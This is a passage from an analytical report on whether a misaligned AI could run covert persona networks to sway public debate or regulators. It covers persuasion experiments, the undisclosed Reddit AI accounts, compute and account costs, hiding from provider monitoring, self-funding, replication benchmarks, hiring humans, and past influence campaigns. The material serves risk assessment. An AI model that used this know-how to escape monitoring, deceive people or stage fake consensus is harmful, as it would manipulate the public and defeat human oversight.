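The most direct test is *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), in which 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Several agents were more likely than one to shift people's opinions, but with five, more people rejected the arguments and moved further from the agents' position. Adding agents may increase persuasion only until people feel outnumbered.

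In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 participants each discuss a question of fact and a question of values with three AI agents, and varied how far the agents agreed. On the factual question, people changed their minds fastest and furthest when all three agents disagreed with them, and least when one disagreed and the other two agreed with them. The differences were smaller and less consistent on the values question.

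In a third arrangement, one agent opposed the participant from the start and the other two adopted its view one after the other. By the end, participants were more confident than those who had faced a lone dissenter throughout. Some people seem to have taken the growing agreement as accumulating evidence. A network could easily stage such conversions, for example by having the retired engineer publicly persuade a doubter. But participants who thought the agents sounded scripted often held firmly to their own views, and an unexplained change of mind made some of them suspicious. The experiment also had no single-agent condition, so it can't show how much the second and third agents added.

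Groups may respond differently from individuals. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time. After each round, partners saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. The researchers varied the share of agents in the group:

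- When agents made up an eighth of the group, they tended to adapt to the humans, and the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group.
- When they made up a third, they supplied 61% of the words in the final vocabulary, but the group agreed 23% less.
- When they made up three quarters, agreement recovered and the agents' way of seeing the shape had completely replaced the humans'.

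People at first resisted copying partners they thought were AI, but increasingly adopted the agents' wording as it became the norm. The agents had no aim of their own, but they behaved alike because they ran on the same model. If the result carries over to arguments people care about, a handful of AI personas would mostly blend into a national debate, but could dominate a specialist forum with 20 active members or a consultation that drew a dozen responses. However, few people care how a shape is described, and many would defend their views on tax or immigration much harder.

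Field evidence on social pressure is older and less specific. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes an experiment in which bots replied to people who had posted racist tweets. Whether the replies reduced the racism depended on the bot's profile, which suggests that a well-chosen false identity can make such messages more effective. The review also covers a large Facebook experiment on how seeing that friends have voted motivates people to vote. Those friends were real, though, so an AI using a false persona would first have to befriend people to influence them in the same way.

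These experiments make it likely that apparent agreement increases persuasion on factual questions and in small groups, and that it can backfire once people suspect coordination. None compared one hidden persona with several in a real community where everyone believed they were dealing with people.

### Disguised AI accounts on Reddit

Only one experiment covered here tested modern AI under false identities on people who hadn't agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge and award a "delta" to comments that change their view. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts received 137 deltas. The most successful condition tailored arguments to personal details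 inferred from each user's posting history. Its comments earned a delta 18% of the time, compared with about 3% for human users.

The accounts often presented themselves as people with relevant experience. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The accounts claimed an identity in 43% of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. They cited formal credentials, which are easier to check, in only 4%. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March, after it had ended, and the moderators first disclosed it to the community on 26 April.

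The experiment was seriously unethical. The researchers profiled users by age, gender, ethnicity and politics without their consent, and the accounts invented traumas and professions to influence them. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the moderators as writing, "We think this was wrong." The university's ethics committee had approved the study. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the university stood by the approval but that the principal investigator received a warning. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

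The scientific problems are nearly as bad. The researchers left out posts that users later deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478. They compared their comments with those of ordinary users, who choose which posts to answer and may write in a hurry. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, another model selected the best, and a researcher checked it before it went out. A delta doesn't show how far someone's view changed or whether the change lasted. If the 137 deltas all went to the released comments, the overall success rate was about 9%, which is half the headline figure but still about three times the human rate.

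The result still has some value as evidence, because nobody paid these users to read the comments and they believed they were arguing with people. However, they had asked strangers to change their minds, and few officials do that. The experiment also provides no evidence about the effect of false consensus, because its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and the accounts almost never appeared in the same one.

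### The sceptics' case

Hugo Mercier, Sacha Altay and Felix Simon, who study misinformation and how people decide what to believe, have argued that fears of mass persuasion by AI are exaggerated. In their view, persuasion has always been limited more by people's attention than by the supply of misleading material, and AI doesn't create more attention. A person who sees hundreds of posts a day won't spend ten minutes on a stranger's views about grid regulation. People are also wary of sources they don't know, especially when the message contradicts what they already believe. Unlike the public that a real campaign has to reach, participants in persuasion experiments have agreed to take part, are paid and read every message.

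Real campaigns have opponents, so a voter who hears from one side's AI may hear from the other side's the next day. The two effects could largely cancel out.

Researchers who find large effects accept much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues write that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for influencing large numbers of people, and that long conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an October 2026 article on influence operations, DiResta still treats it as an open question whether foreign campaigns that use AI influence public opinion.

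A recent field experiment also supports the sceptics, because it suggests that small friendly gestures from a stranger achieve very little. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) sent awards and short compliments to Reddit users from two accounts, one openly labelled as a bot and one that looked human. Across 2,442 observations, they found no sign that awards made people post more. People posted less when the bot said it had picked the winner by lottery, but that result may be due to chance because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them.

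But users were significantly more likely to reply to the account that looked human. Replies are very useful to a system that persuades best in conversation, though the experiment ended before any conversation could follow.

Later data weaken some of the other objections. An effect of 1.9 points remained after five to ten months, but it should have vanished once the study ended if participants had only been telling researchers what they wanted to hear. People also gave up real money and signed real petitions. In the 2026 contest, AI had a significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups into which researchers divided participants by politics, age and other characteristics. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one unusual kind of volunteer, though people who would never join such a study might respond differently. Wariness of AI seems to offer little protection,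 since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

The attention objection has held up best. No experiment has shown AI personas holding the attention of a large, uninterested public. A remaining effect of 1.9 points would be of little use to a system that needed months of work to get each conversation. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but nobody has tested that either.

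The difficulty of getting attention protects institutions less, because paying attention is part of their job. A regulator that opens a consultation has to read the responses, including those from strangers, and an official who works on an obscure rule may be glad to hear from anyone who understands it. A persona network could reach these officials without winning over the public. But they are also better informed than most survey participants and have more reason to check who is writing to them. In the 2026 contest, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

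## What money, computing power, accounts and human help would it need?

Writing posts for a network of false identities costs very little. At late-2026 prices, a system could run a thousand busy identities for $26 to $1,120 a day, depending on the model, and a new account on most large platforms costs well under a dollar. It would be much harder for the system to find identities that people trust, a person who can sign a contract, and somewhere to run unnoticed for months.

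### A place to run

The forum post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* divides unauthorised AI systems into those that run inside the developer's systems and stolen copies that run elsewhere. A persona network could also run in the account of a customer who was using the model for something else, or use an open model on rented machines.

| Place to run | Who pays | Main difficulty in going unnoticed |
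|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | The developer | Staff and software watch this work more closely than any other |
| A customer's account | The customer | The customer sees the bill, and the provider can see the text |
| A stolen copy of the model | The system | The theft is conspicuous, and a large model then needs many costly chips |
| An open model on rented machines | The system | The rental company has a customer it can ask questions about |

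A customer's account is probably the easiest place to start, because the agent already runs there with permission to use tools. The trading system in the electricity example began this way. A large company might overlook an extra $100 a day on its AI bill, though a small one probably wouldn't. The provider may also notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A reviewer who looked at the trading agent's output during that time would find the letters it wrote while posing as a retired engineer.

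An open model on rented machines would avoid such monitoring, but a misaligned commercial model that used one would be relying on a different model, which wouldn't share its goals, to run its campaign. The commercial model would have to write instructions saying what it wanted, and an investigator could find them.

### The price of text

AI companies bill by the token, a word fragment that averages about four characters in English. If a thousand personas each post or reply 50 times a day, using 2,000 tokens each time, the network uses 1,000 × 50 × 2,000 = 100 million tokens a day. That costs $100 a day at $1 per million tokens, or $500 a day at $5 per million.

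AI companies charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). The table assumes that each post takes 1,800 tokens of input, such as the discussion so far and notes on the persona, and 200 tokens of output, or about 150 words. The prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* for September 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* for October and the Fable 5.2 page for November.

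| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 / $0.66 | $26 | $9,600 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $140 | $51,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $560 | $204,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1,120 | $409,000 |

DeepSeek doubles its prices at peak hours, and Anthropic halves the prices of the first two Claude models for work that can wait.

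Two thousand tokens are enough for a comment, but a character who remembers a long correspondence needs more. If the system reread 50,000 tokens of history before every post, it would read 2.5 billion tokens a day, at a cost of $550 with the cheapest model in the table and $20,000 with the most expensive. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that Fable 5.2 has stored from a recent request, so the $20,000 could fall to about $500 if nearly all the history were billed at that rate.

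A patient campaign needs far fewer messages. Suppose the engineer, the consumers' group and the newsletter from the electricity example each send five messages a day, and the system reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each message. With Fable 5.2, that costs $6.60 a day, or about $2,400 a year. A system trying to influence only a few officials could afford to use the best model on all of them.

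Running an open model independently costs more at this scale. A hundred million tokens a day is about 1,160 a second, which one server with eight high-end chips could probably handle if the model were of moderate size. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $576 a day, several times what DeepSeek charges for the same amount of text, because the renter also pays for idle time. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, had risen by 40%. Several hundred dollars a day is a modest sum for an organisation, but an AI system would need a source of income to pay it.

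### Accounts that pass checks

Most platforms text a code to confirm that a new account belongs to someone with a phone. Sellers supply that confirmation for a fee, and researchers at Cambridge track their prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, introduced in *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, December 2025). The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to the accompanying paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

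Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a confirmation was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The price was much higher in Australia ($3.24) and Japan ($4.93) because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. A thousand confirmations would cost $260 at the American price and $4,930 at the Japanese price.

The Cambridge researchers succeeded in verifying American Facebook accounts 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At the lower rate, a buyer who had to pay for failures would spend about $1,240 instead of $260. Maor Sellek's description of IntelEye implies a success rate of about 10%, with only about 1,000 of 10,000 purchased accounts working, but 10,000 confirmations would still cost only $2,600.

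In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of an account also rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. Users of these apps can see the country code of a phone number, so the researchers think that influence campaigns have to buy local accounts. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can discuss another country's election without looking odd. WhatsApp accounts were among the most expensive but cost only $1.02 on average, so these increases would hardly affect a campaign's budget.

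That money buys an account that has passed one check but has no friends or history. An AI system might also find such an account harder to obtain than the price suggests. Mythos 5, for example, abandoned a simulated attack partly because it lacked an email account.

In a benign test, too, an agent had the skills for a task but lacked some of the access it needed. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an agent to publish an app on Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, write its privacy policy and submit it, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these interventions resulted from a software crash or from Apple's rules, such as a block on automated clicks in two-factor login windows. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find the login details that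 the researchers had given it. A hidden system would have nobody to step in or to supply an Apple developer account.

### Earning a living

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine what an AI system would need to support itself without a human sponsor. Its expected income E[*R*] has to cover its operating costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

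The last term covers wasted work, which could be large for an agent that often fails. Nobody had a good measure of whether agents meet this condition, because tests usually record whether an agent finishes a task but not what the attempt cost.

In one of the few examples that include income, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. That would just cover the $26 a day needed to run a thousand personas on the cheapest model in the table, but only about a fifth of the cost of running them on Claude Haiku 4.5.

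AI agents are quickly becoming able to do better-paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and 3D modelling. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a success rate of 2.5% on the index as evidence that agents were far from earning a living. That argument was much weaker by November, when Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

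An AI system that can complete freelance projects would still have to find clients, pass a platform's checks and have somewhere to receive the money. Qu and colleagues note that an agent would have great difficulty using a bank because it has no legal identity of its own. They also point out that even an agent with plenty of money remains tied to its host or to an account that requires identification, and that whoever controls these can stop it. The same obstacles apply to income from fraud, except that fraud doesn't require satisfied clients.

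### From income to copies

In July 2023, METR proposed an early version of this problem, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR asked whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles. A program that an agent wrote to call the same model through the developer's paid service would count as a copy, so the model's weights didn't have to leave the developer.

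In November 2024 METR developed the idea into a threat model called rogue replication, in which agents that nobody controls make money, use it to get more computing power, and run more copies, which can make more money. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes it, the agents must also keep those copies running and adapt to security measures. Qu and colleagues add that the agents survive only if new copies start faster than defenders shut old ones down.

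Buying computing power may be the easiest step to block. Police struggle to stop online fraud, but a company that rents out large numbers of chips can check who its customers are. Most adults could also learn to buy computing power, so an agent that manages it has shown only fairly modest ability.

A persona network doesn't need such growth. One copy could write for a thousand personas in turn, and a few trusted personas might matter more than a million copies. This route therefore needs far less computing power than METR's model requires, but much more trust from particular people.

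Researchers have since tested many of these skills. RepliBench is a set of 20 evaluations that AISI built to test the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks call "know your customer". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60%.

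Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it. All the tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and a real system would have to do them in sequence without getting caught. AISI thought that models at the time were unlikely to succeed at this outside the laboratory. The success rate on identity checks deserves particular caution because *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists those checks, lasting deployment and realistic security among the main remaining obstacles.

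Later work suggests that the installation stage has become easier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports that models broke into other computers and copied themselves onto them, including along a chain of machines in different places. People set up these experiments, so they are evidence that models can do this, not that they tend to.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, is more sceptical. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. But that rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication. The review also covered only models available up to mid-2025, before the May 2026 experiments and the rise in freelance scores.

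Attention has moved from escaped agents to those still inside AI companies. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that would require safeguards. By late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) stated the aim of assessing near-term loss-of-control risk across the whole industry. In its May 2026 study, the subject of 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR examined whether AI systems could already start unauthorised runs on their developers' machines. A system that could do so would not have to pay for computing power, so most of the reasoning about income would no longer apply to it.

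### Hiring people

AI models could get people to do small tasks for them before they could reliably do much else. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself. It couldn't, because its plans kept failing. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it did get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, by making up a cover story. The testers had set out to look for such abilities, though news reports presented this as a model spontaneously hiring a human.

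Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a website built for this. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. About a third came through channels designed for software, and the median pay was $25 per worker. One listing was for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. An automated system hired people to phone a public library and report what they learned. Some other listings were for help with fraud.

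A person may be behind a listing that software posts, and Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule this out even for accounts that posted several jobs within minutes. They describe misaligned agents on the site as only "partially observed". Workers know even less, since the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings. An agent that hired someone there wouldn't need to lie about what it was.

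The supply of willing workers looks large. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports a company figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups by July. But when Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, requesters had filled only about 1% to 2.5% of the 12,049 places in the 303 listings, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. One of the two researchers completed a small task as part of his application and never heard back. The site showed that people would apply for such jobs, but there was still little evidence that agents could manage them.

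Everyone an AI system hires is a potential witness, so each added person raises the chance that someone will give the network away, even if each one probably won't. Workers keep messages and payment records, and they talk to their friends. The system is also hiring strangers. The commentator who wrote the JURIST article, for example, had signed up as a worker out of curiosity. Public listings are also easy to search. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, mostly based on suspicious wording, which flagged 52 listings, 51 of which they had already judged abusive.

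The system could limit this danger by telling people as little as possible, but then they could do only simple jobs. A courier doesn't need to know why a parcel matters, but the lawyer in the electricity example needed a client, documents and an explanation of what the consumers' group wanted, and she could have asked to meet its members. The people most useful for winning over an institution generally have professional reasons to ask such questions.

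They also cost more than $25. If the lawyer charged $300 an hour for 40 hours of work, her bill would be $12,000, about five times the cost of a year's writing for the three personas who hired her.

### What more money wouldn't buy

With ten times the budget, a system could have ten times as many commenters by the next morning, but it couldn't add another year of helpful answers to the history of a fake persona, such as a retired engineer. A thousand copies of the system would take about as long as one to build a relationship with someone, because that person has limited time and sees no reason to hurry. The system could buy an older account, but the account's history would reflect someone else's interests and friends.

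Legal standing is also scarce because real people must found a company and open its bank account, and a suspicious regulator could ask to see them. Otherwise, a company with no people might be an ideal persona for an AI. Forty years ago, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned, as JURIST recalls, that a company could lose all its people without outsiders noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same.

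The scarcest input depends partly on where the system starts. An escaped copy needs a stable place to run before its reputation matters, and in AISI's tests keeping access to a machine was one of the things models did worst. An agent working inside a real company can get computing power easily but lacks trusted identities and time. Unlike the escaped copy, it might be able to use its employer's legal standing by hiring a lawyer in the company's name, with the bill going to the company.

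## How often have covert influence campaigns changed who holds power?

Nobody has shown that a campaign run mainly through fake online accounts put anyone into national office or removed them from it. Foreign governments that helped one side in an election had more effect. When the United States secretly tried to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, it succeeded about 40 percent of the time. Those efforts relied mostly on money, local allies and armed force, which an AI system working through fake identities would first have to obtain.

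### Choosing a comparison set

The success rate of covert influence campaigns depends on which attempts it includes. Ideally, the past cases would share the methods and aim of a self-directed AI campaign, and would have been selected without regard to whether they succeeded. No available set of cases meets all three conditions.

| Comparison set | Similarity of method | Similarity of aim | Who finds the cases |
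|---|---|---|---|
| Online persona campaigns | High: false identities run from a distance | Mixed: many only spread a message | Platforms, AI companies and journalists |
| Covert interventions in elections | Low: mostly cash and advice for real parties | High | Historians, often decades later |
| Covert attempts to change a government | Low: coups, armed groups and money | High | Historians, often decades later |

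Frauds and infiltrations use false identities too, but they usually aim at money or access and have a separate record.

The definition of success matters as much as the choice of cases. In the electricity example, the regulator withdrew a rule but nobody lost their job, so the campaign would count as a failure in every row of the table. Covert campaigns could therefore rarely change who holds power but win smaller decisions more often, and nobody has counted those smaller wins.

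### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

The best study of a persona campaign's effect on voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during 2016 and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds, so they could compare each person's views before and after exposure.

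Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the campaign's posts in the eight months before the vote. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and in the last month the typical user saw none. Averaged over all users, people saw about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

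Exposure had no detectable relationship with people's views on eight policy issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. The central estimate was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, and in 95% of the simulations any change in his favour was below 0.7 points. That limit seems uncomfortably close to Trump's narrowest decisive margin, 0.77 points in Wisconsin, but only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If 0.7% of those users had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump and nobody else had changed their vote, the national margin would have moved by about 0.3 points.

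Exposure wasn't random, so the study can't establish cause and effect. Eady and colleagues also looked only at Twitter posts, not Facebook or Instagram, and didn't study Russia's theft and release of Democratic Party emails.

### Rating campaigns by how far they spread

Few campaigns get a study like that, because researchers rarely have surveys from before a campaign began. Most investigators instead use a scale that Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, proposed for rating campaigns while they are still running. He argues in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) that outsiders can't measure changes in opinion in real time but can see whether a message moves from one community to another.

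| Category | What has to happen | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish network posted 15,000 tweets in minutes and faded within hours |
| 2 | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | Hundreds of pro-China accounts got reactions only from one another |
| 3 | It spreads on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before news coverage |
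| 4 | Mainstream media report it | Reuters briefly carried an Iranian false story about Qatar's World Cup |
| 5 | A prominent person or group amplifies it | WikiLeaks offered to host the stolen Democratic emails |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The Democratic Party's chair resigned after the emails came out |

The last two examples are from the same operation, and of Nimmo's cases they come closest to a persona changing who holds power. Russian military intelligence stole thousands of emails from the Democratic National Committee, invented a "hacktivist" to distribute them and pitched the material to journalists. The committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, lost her party post as a result, but the damage came from the real emails rather than from the persona that distributed them.

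A campaign can get a high rating without achieving its aim. A politician can repeat a false story in a debate and lose the vote, and a call for violence counts as Category 6 even if nobody acts on it. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, and a Facebook invitation encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen protesters joined one rally and about 60 joined the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo first considered the operation a success, but later concluded that he couldn't tell without knowing what the Russians had wanted.

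The scale can also miss important campaigns. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* says it suits campaigns that seek to go viral but is limited for those that don't depend on wide exposure. A fake engineer who wins over one regulator by email might never appear on any platform, and investigators would have nothing to rate until the regulator changed a rule.

### How OpenAI has rated the campaigns it exposed

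OpenAI has used Nimmo's scale to rate the influence campaigns it finds on ChatGPT. It had exposed 30 campaigns by October 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Few scored above 2 (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, 2026), and none of the first five did (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024).

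Low ratings usually mean that almost no real people responded. OpenAI rated two campaigns Category 2. In High Five, a commenting campaign, it found that no comment got more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most got none. In Nine-emdash Line, the accounts often got replies only from one another. Tech and Tariffs, a smaller campaign that stayed on one platform, was rated Category 1. The accounts that tried to turn Americans against new data centres had a popular grievance to exploit, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond their own activity.

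A high view count can be weak evidence of influence. The Stop News campaign got about 255,000 views on 50 YouTube videos, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that news media had cited them. The campaign's main X account had 172 followers. OpenAI had originally put the campaign in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with other organisations.

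The International Burke Institute, the fake research institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, had taken much more work. This "expert community", supposedly based in Israel, published an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia and claimed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt notes that at least three of the supposed affiliates had worked with the council and had never heard of the institute.

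All this preparation drew little attention. The institute's posts typically got few views and its official accounts had few subscribers, although related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category 3. The institute's website was still publishing in September. Brandt thinks what the institute's creators built matters more than whom they reached. Brandt might be right if someone later cites the index in a real policy debate, but nobody has reported such a case.

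Two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 did better. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark. Bogus Bylines, which came from Iran, used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the same operators' social media comments Category 2. An earlier Chinese campaign, Sponsored Discontent, had also reached Category 4 by placing long articles in Latin American media, though OpenAI thought the operators might have paid for some of them.

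Dark Clark, a Russian campaign, was the first that OpenAI rated 5. Its operators ran a research centre in Latin America through a persona called Mia Clark, and the centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators also posed as a Peruvian education authority and wrote to schools in Lima, telling them to hold events on Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a school held such an event, a Polish outlet reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring people who professed support for Bandera.

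This chain of events began with a false email, and its known result was one politician's suggestion. In Bolivia, the same operators released a fake recording about water supplies during anti-government protests, and the government had to deny it. OpenAI learned much of this from the operators' reports to their superiors, in which they also took credit for events they hadn't caused.

None of the 30 campaigns reached Category 6. The ones that got furthest went through real news outlets, and OpenAI finds that such campaigns generally tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. An AI system would have the same incentive to find an editor, a researcher or a school willing to carry its message.

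Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the strong effects of AI persuasion in experiments haven't appeared in the real world. The public record supports this so far, although few researchers have had the data to check. Detecting an effect like the one Eady and colleagues searched for requires opinion surveys that began before the campaign did, and nobody has published any for the agent-run campaigns of 2026.

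Some operators may not be trying to change opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study by Clemson University researchers of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The researchers followed the stories from social media into Google searches because the campaign's operators seem to be trying to influence what people talk about. A surge in searches could embarrass a leader without changing any votes, and that effect would not show up in opinion surveys or election results.

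### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the hardest case to classify. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election.

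The allegations came mainly from intelligence summaries that President Klaus Iohannis declassified on 4 December. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. The domestic intelligence service thought the methods suggested a state was involved, and another document described Russian hostility towards Romania in general terms.

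The documents offered much better evidence of hidden promotion than of Russian control, since they didn't publicly trace the accounts or the money to Moscow. Later in December the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the online campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to help him. In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and described a wider Russian influence effort, but the indictment doesn't prove either allegation.

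Nobody has shown how many votes the promotion changed. Georgescu finished about four points ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the run-off, so the accounts would have had to supply roughly one in six of his votes to get him through. That is possible for a little-known candidate whose supporters found him on TikTok. But many Romanians were angry with the governing parties, and a popular video can spread without fake accounts.

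The annulment itself changed who held power. It cancelled a run-off that Georgescu might have won and kept Iohannis in office beyond his term, until he resigned in February 2025. The authorities then barred Georgescu from the new election, and in May Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, beat another far-right candidate by about 54% to 46%. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't cancel elections based on classified intelligence alone.

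The campaign did not get Georgescu elected, but if its aim was to damage trust in Romanian democracy, the court may have contributed more to that damage than the TikTok accounts did. The case would presumably be a 6 on Nimmo's scale because it provoked a concrete official response, even though that response was directed against the candidate the campaign had promoted.

### Covert help in foreign elections

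Governments interfered in foreign elections long before social media. Dov Levin's dataset covers 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in a national election between 1946 and 2000. The United States made 81 of them. The two powers intervened in about one in nine of the competitive national elections in that period, and about two-thirds of their interventions were covert.

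*When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin, 2016) estimates that an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about 3 percentage points on average. Open interventions worked better than covert ones. One likely reason is that a threat to cut off aid can influence voters only if they hear about it.

A gain of 3 points can decide only a fairly close election, because it changes the gap between the top two candidates by at most 6 points, and only if all of it comes from the main opponent. In Chile's 1964 election, the CIA secretly paid more than half the campaign costs of Eduardo Frei, who beat Salvador Allende by about 17 points. If this support gave Frei only an average boost, he would have won without it. But the support was much greater than average, so its effect could have been larger too.

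Levin's figure is a statistical estimate, because great powers don't choose elections at random. They tend to step in when a friendly party is in trouble, which could make their help look less effective than it is. They also need a local party that will accept the help. In a typical covert intervention, the great power gave that party cash, campaign advice or damaging material about its rivals. The party already had candidates, members and voters who knew its name.

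### Covert attempts to change a government

The highest success rate comes from Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018), a study of American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. O'Rourke found 64 covert attempts and six open ones. Forces backed by the United States took power in 25 of the covert cases, or 39%.

That average hides large differences between methods. In a 2016 article for *The Washington Post*, O'Rourke had used a slightly different count of 66 covert attempts and divided them by method:

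| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting a party in an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Supporting a coup | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Supporting armed groups or dissidents | 36 | 5 | 14% |

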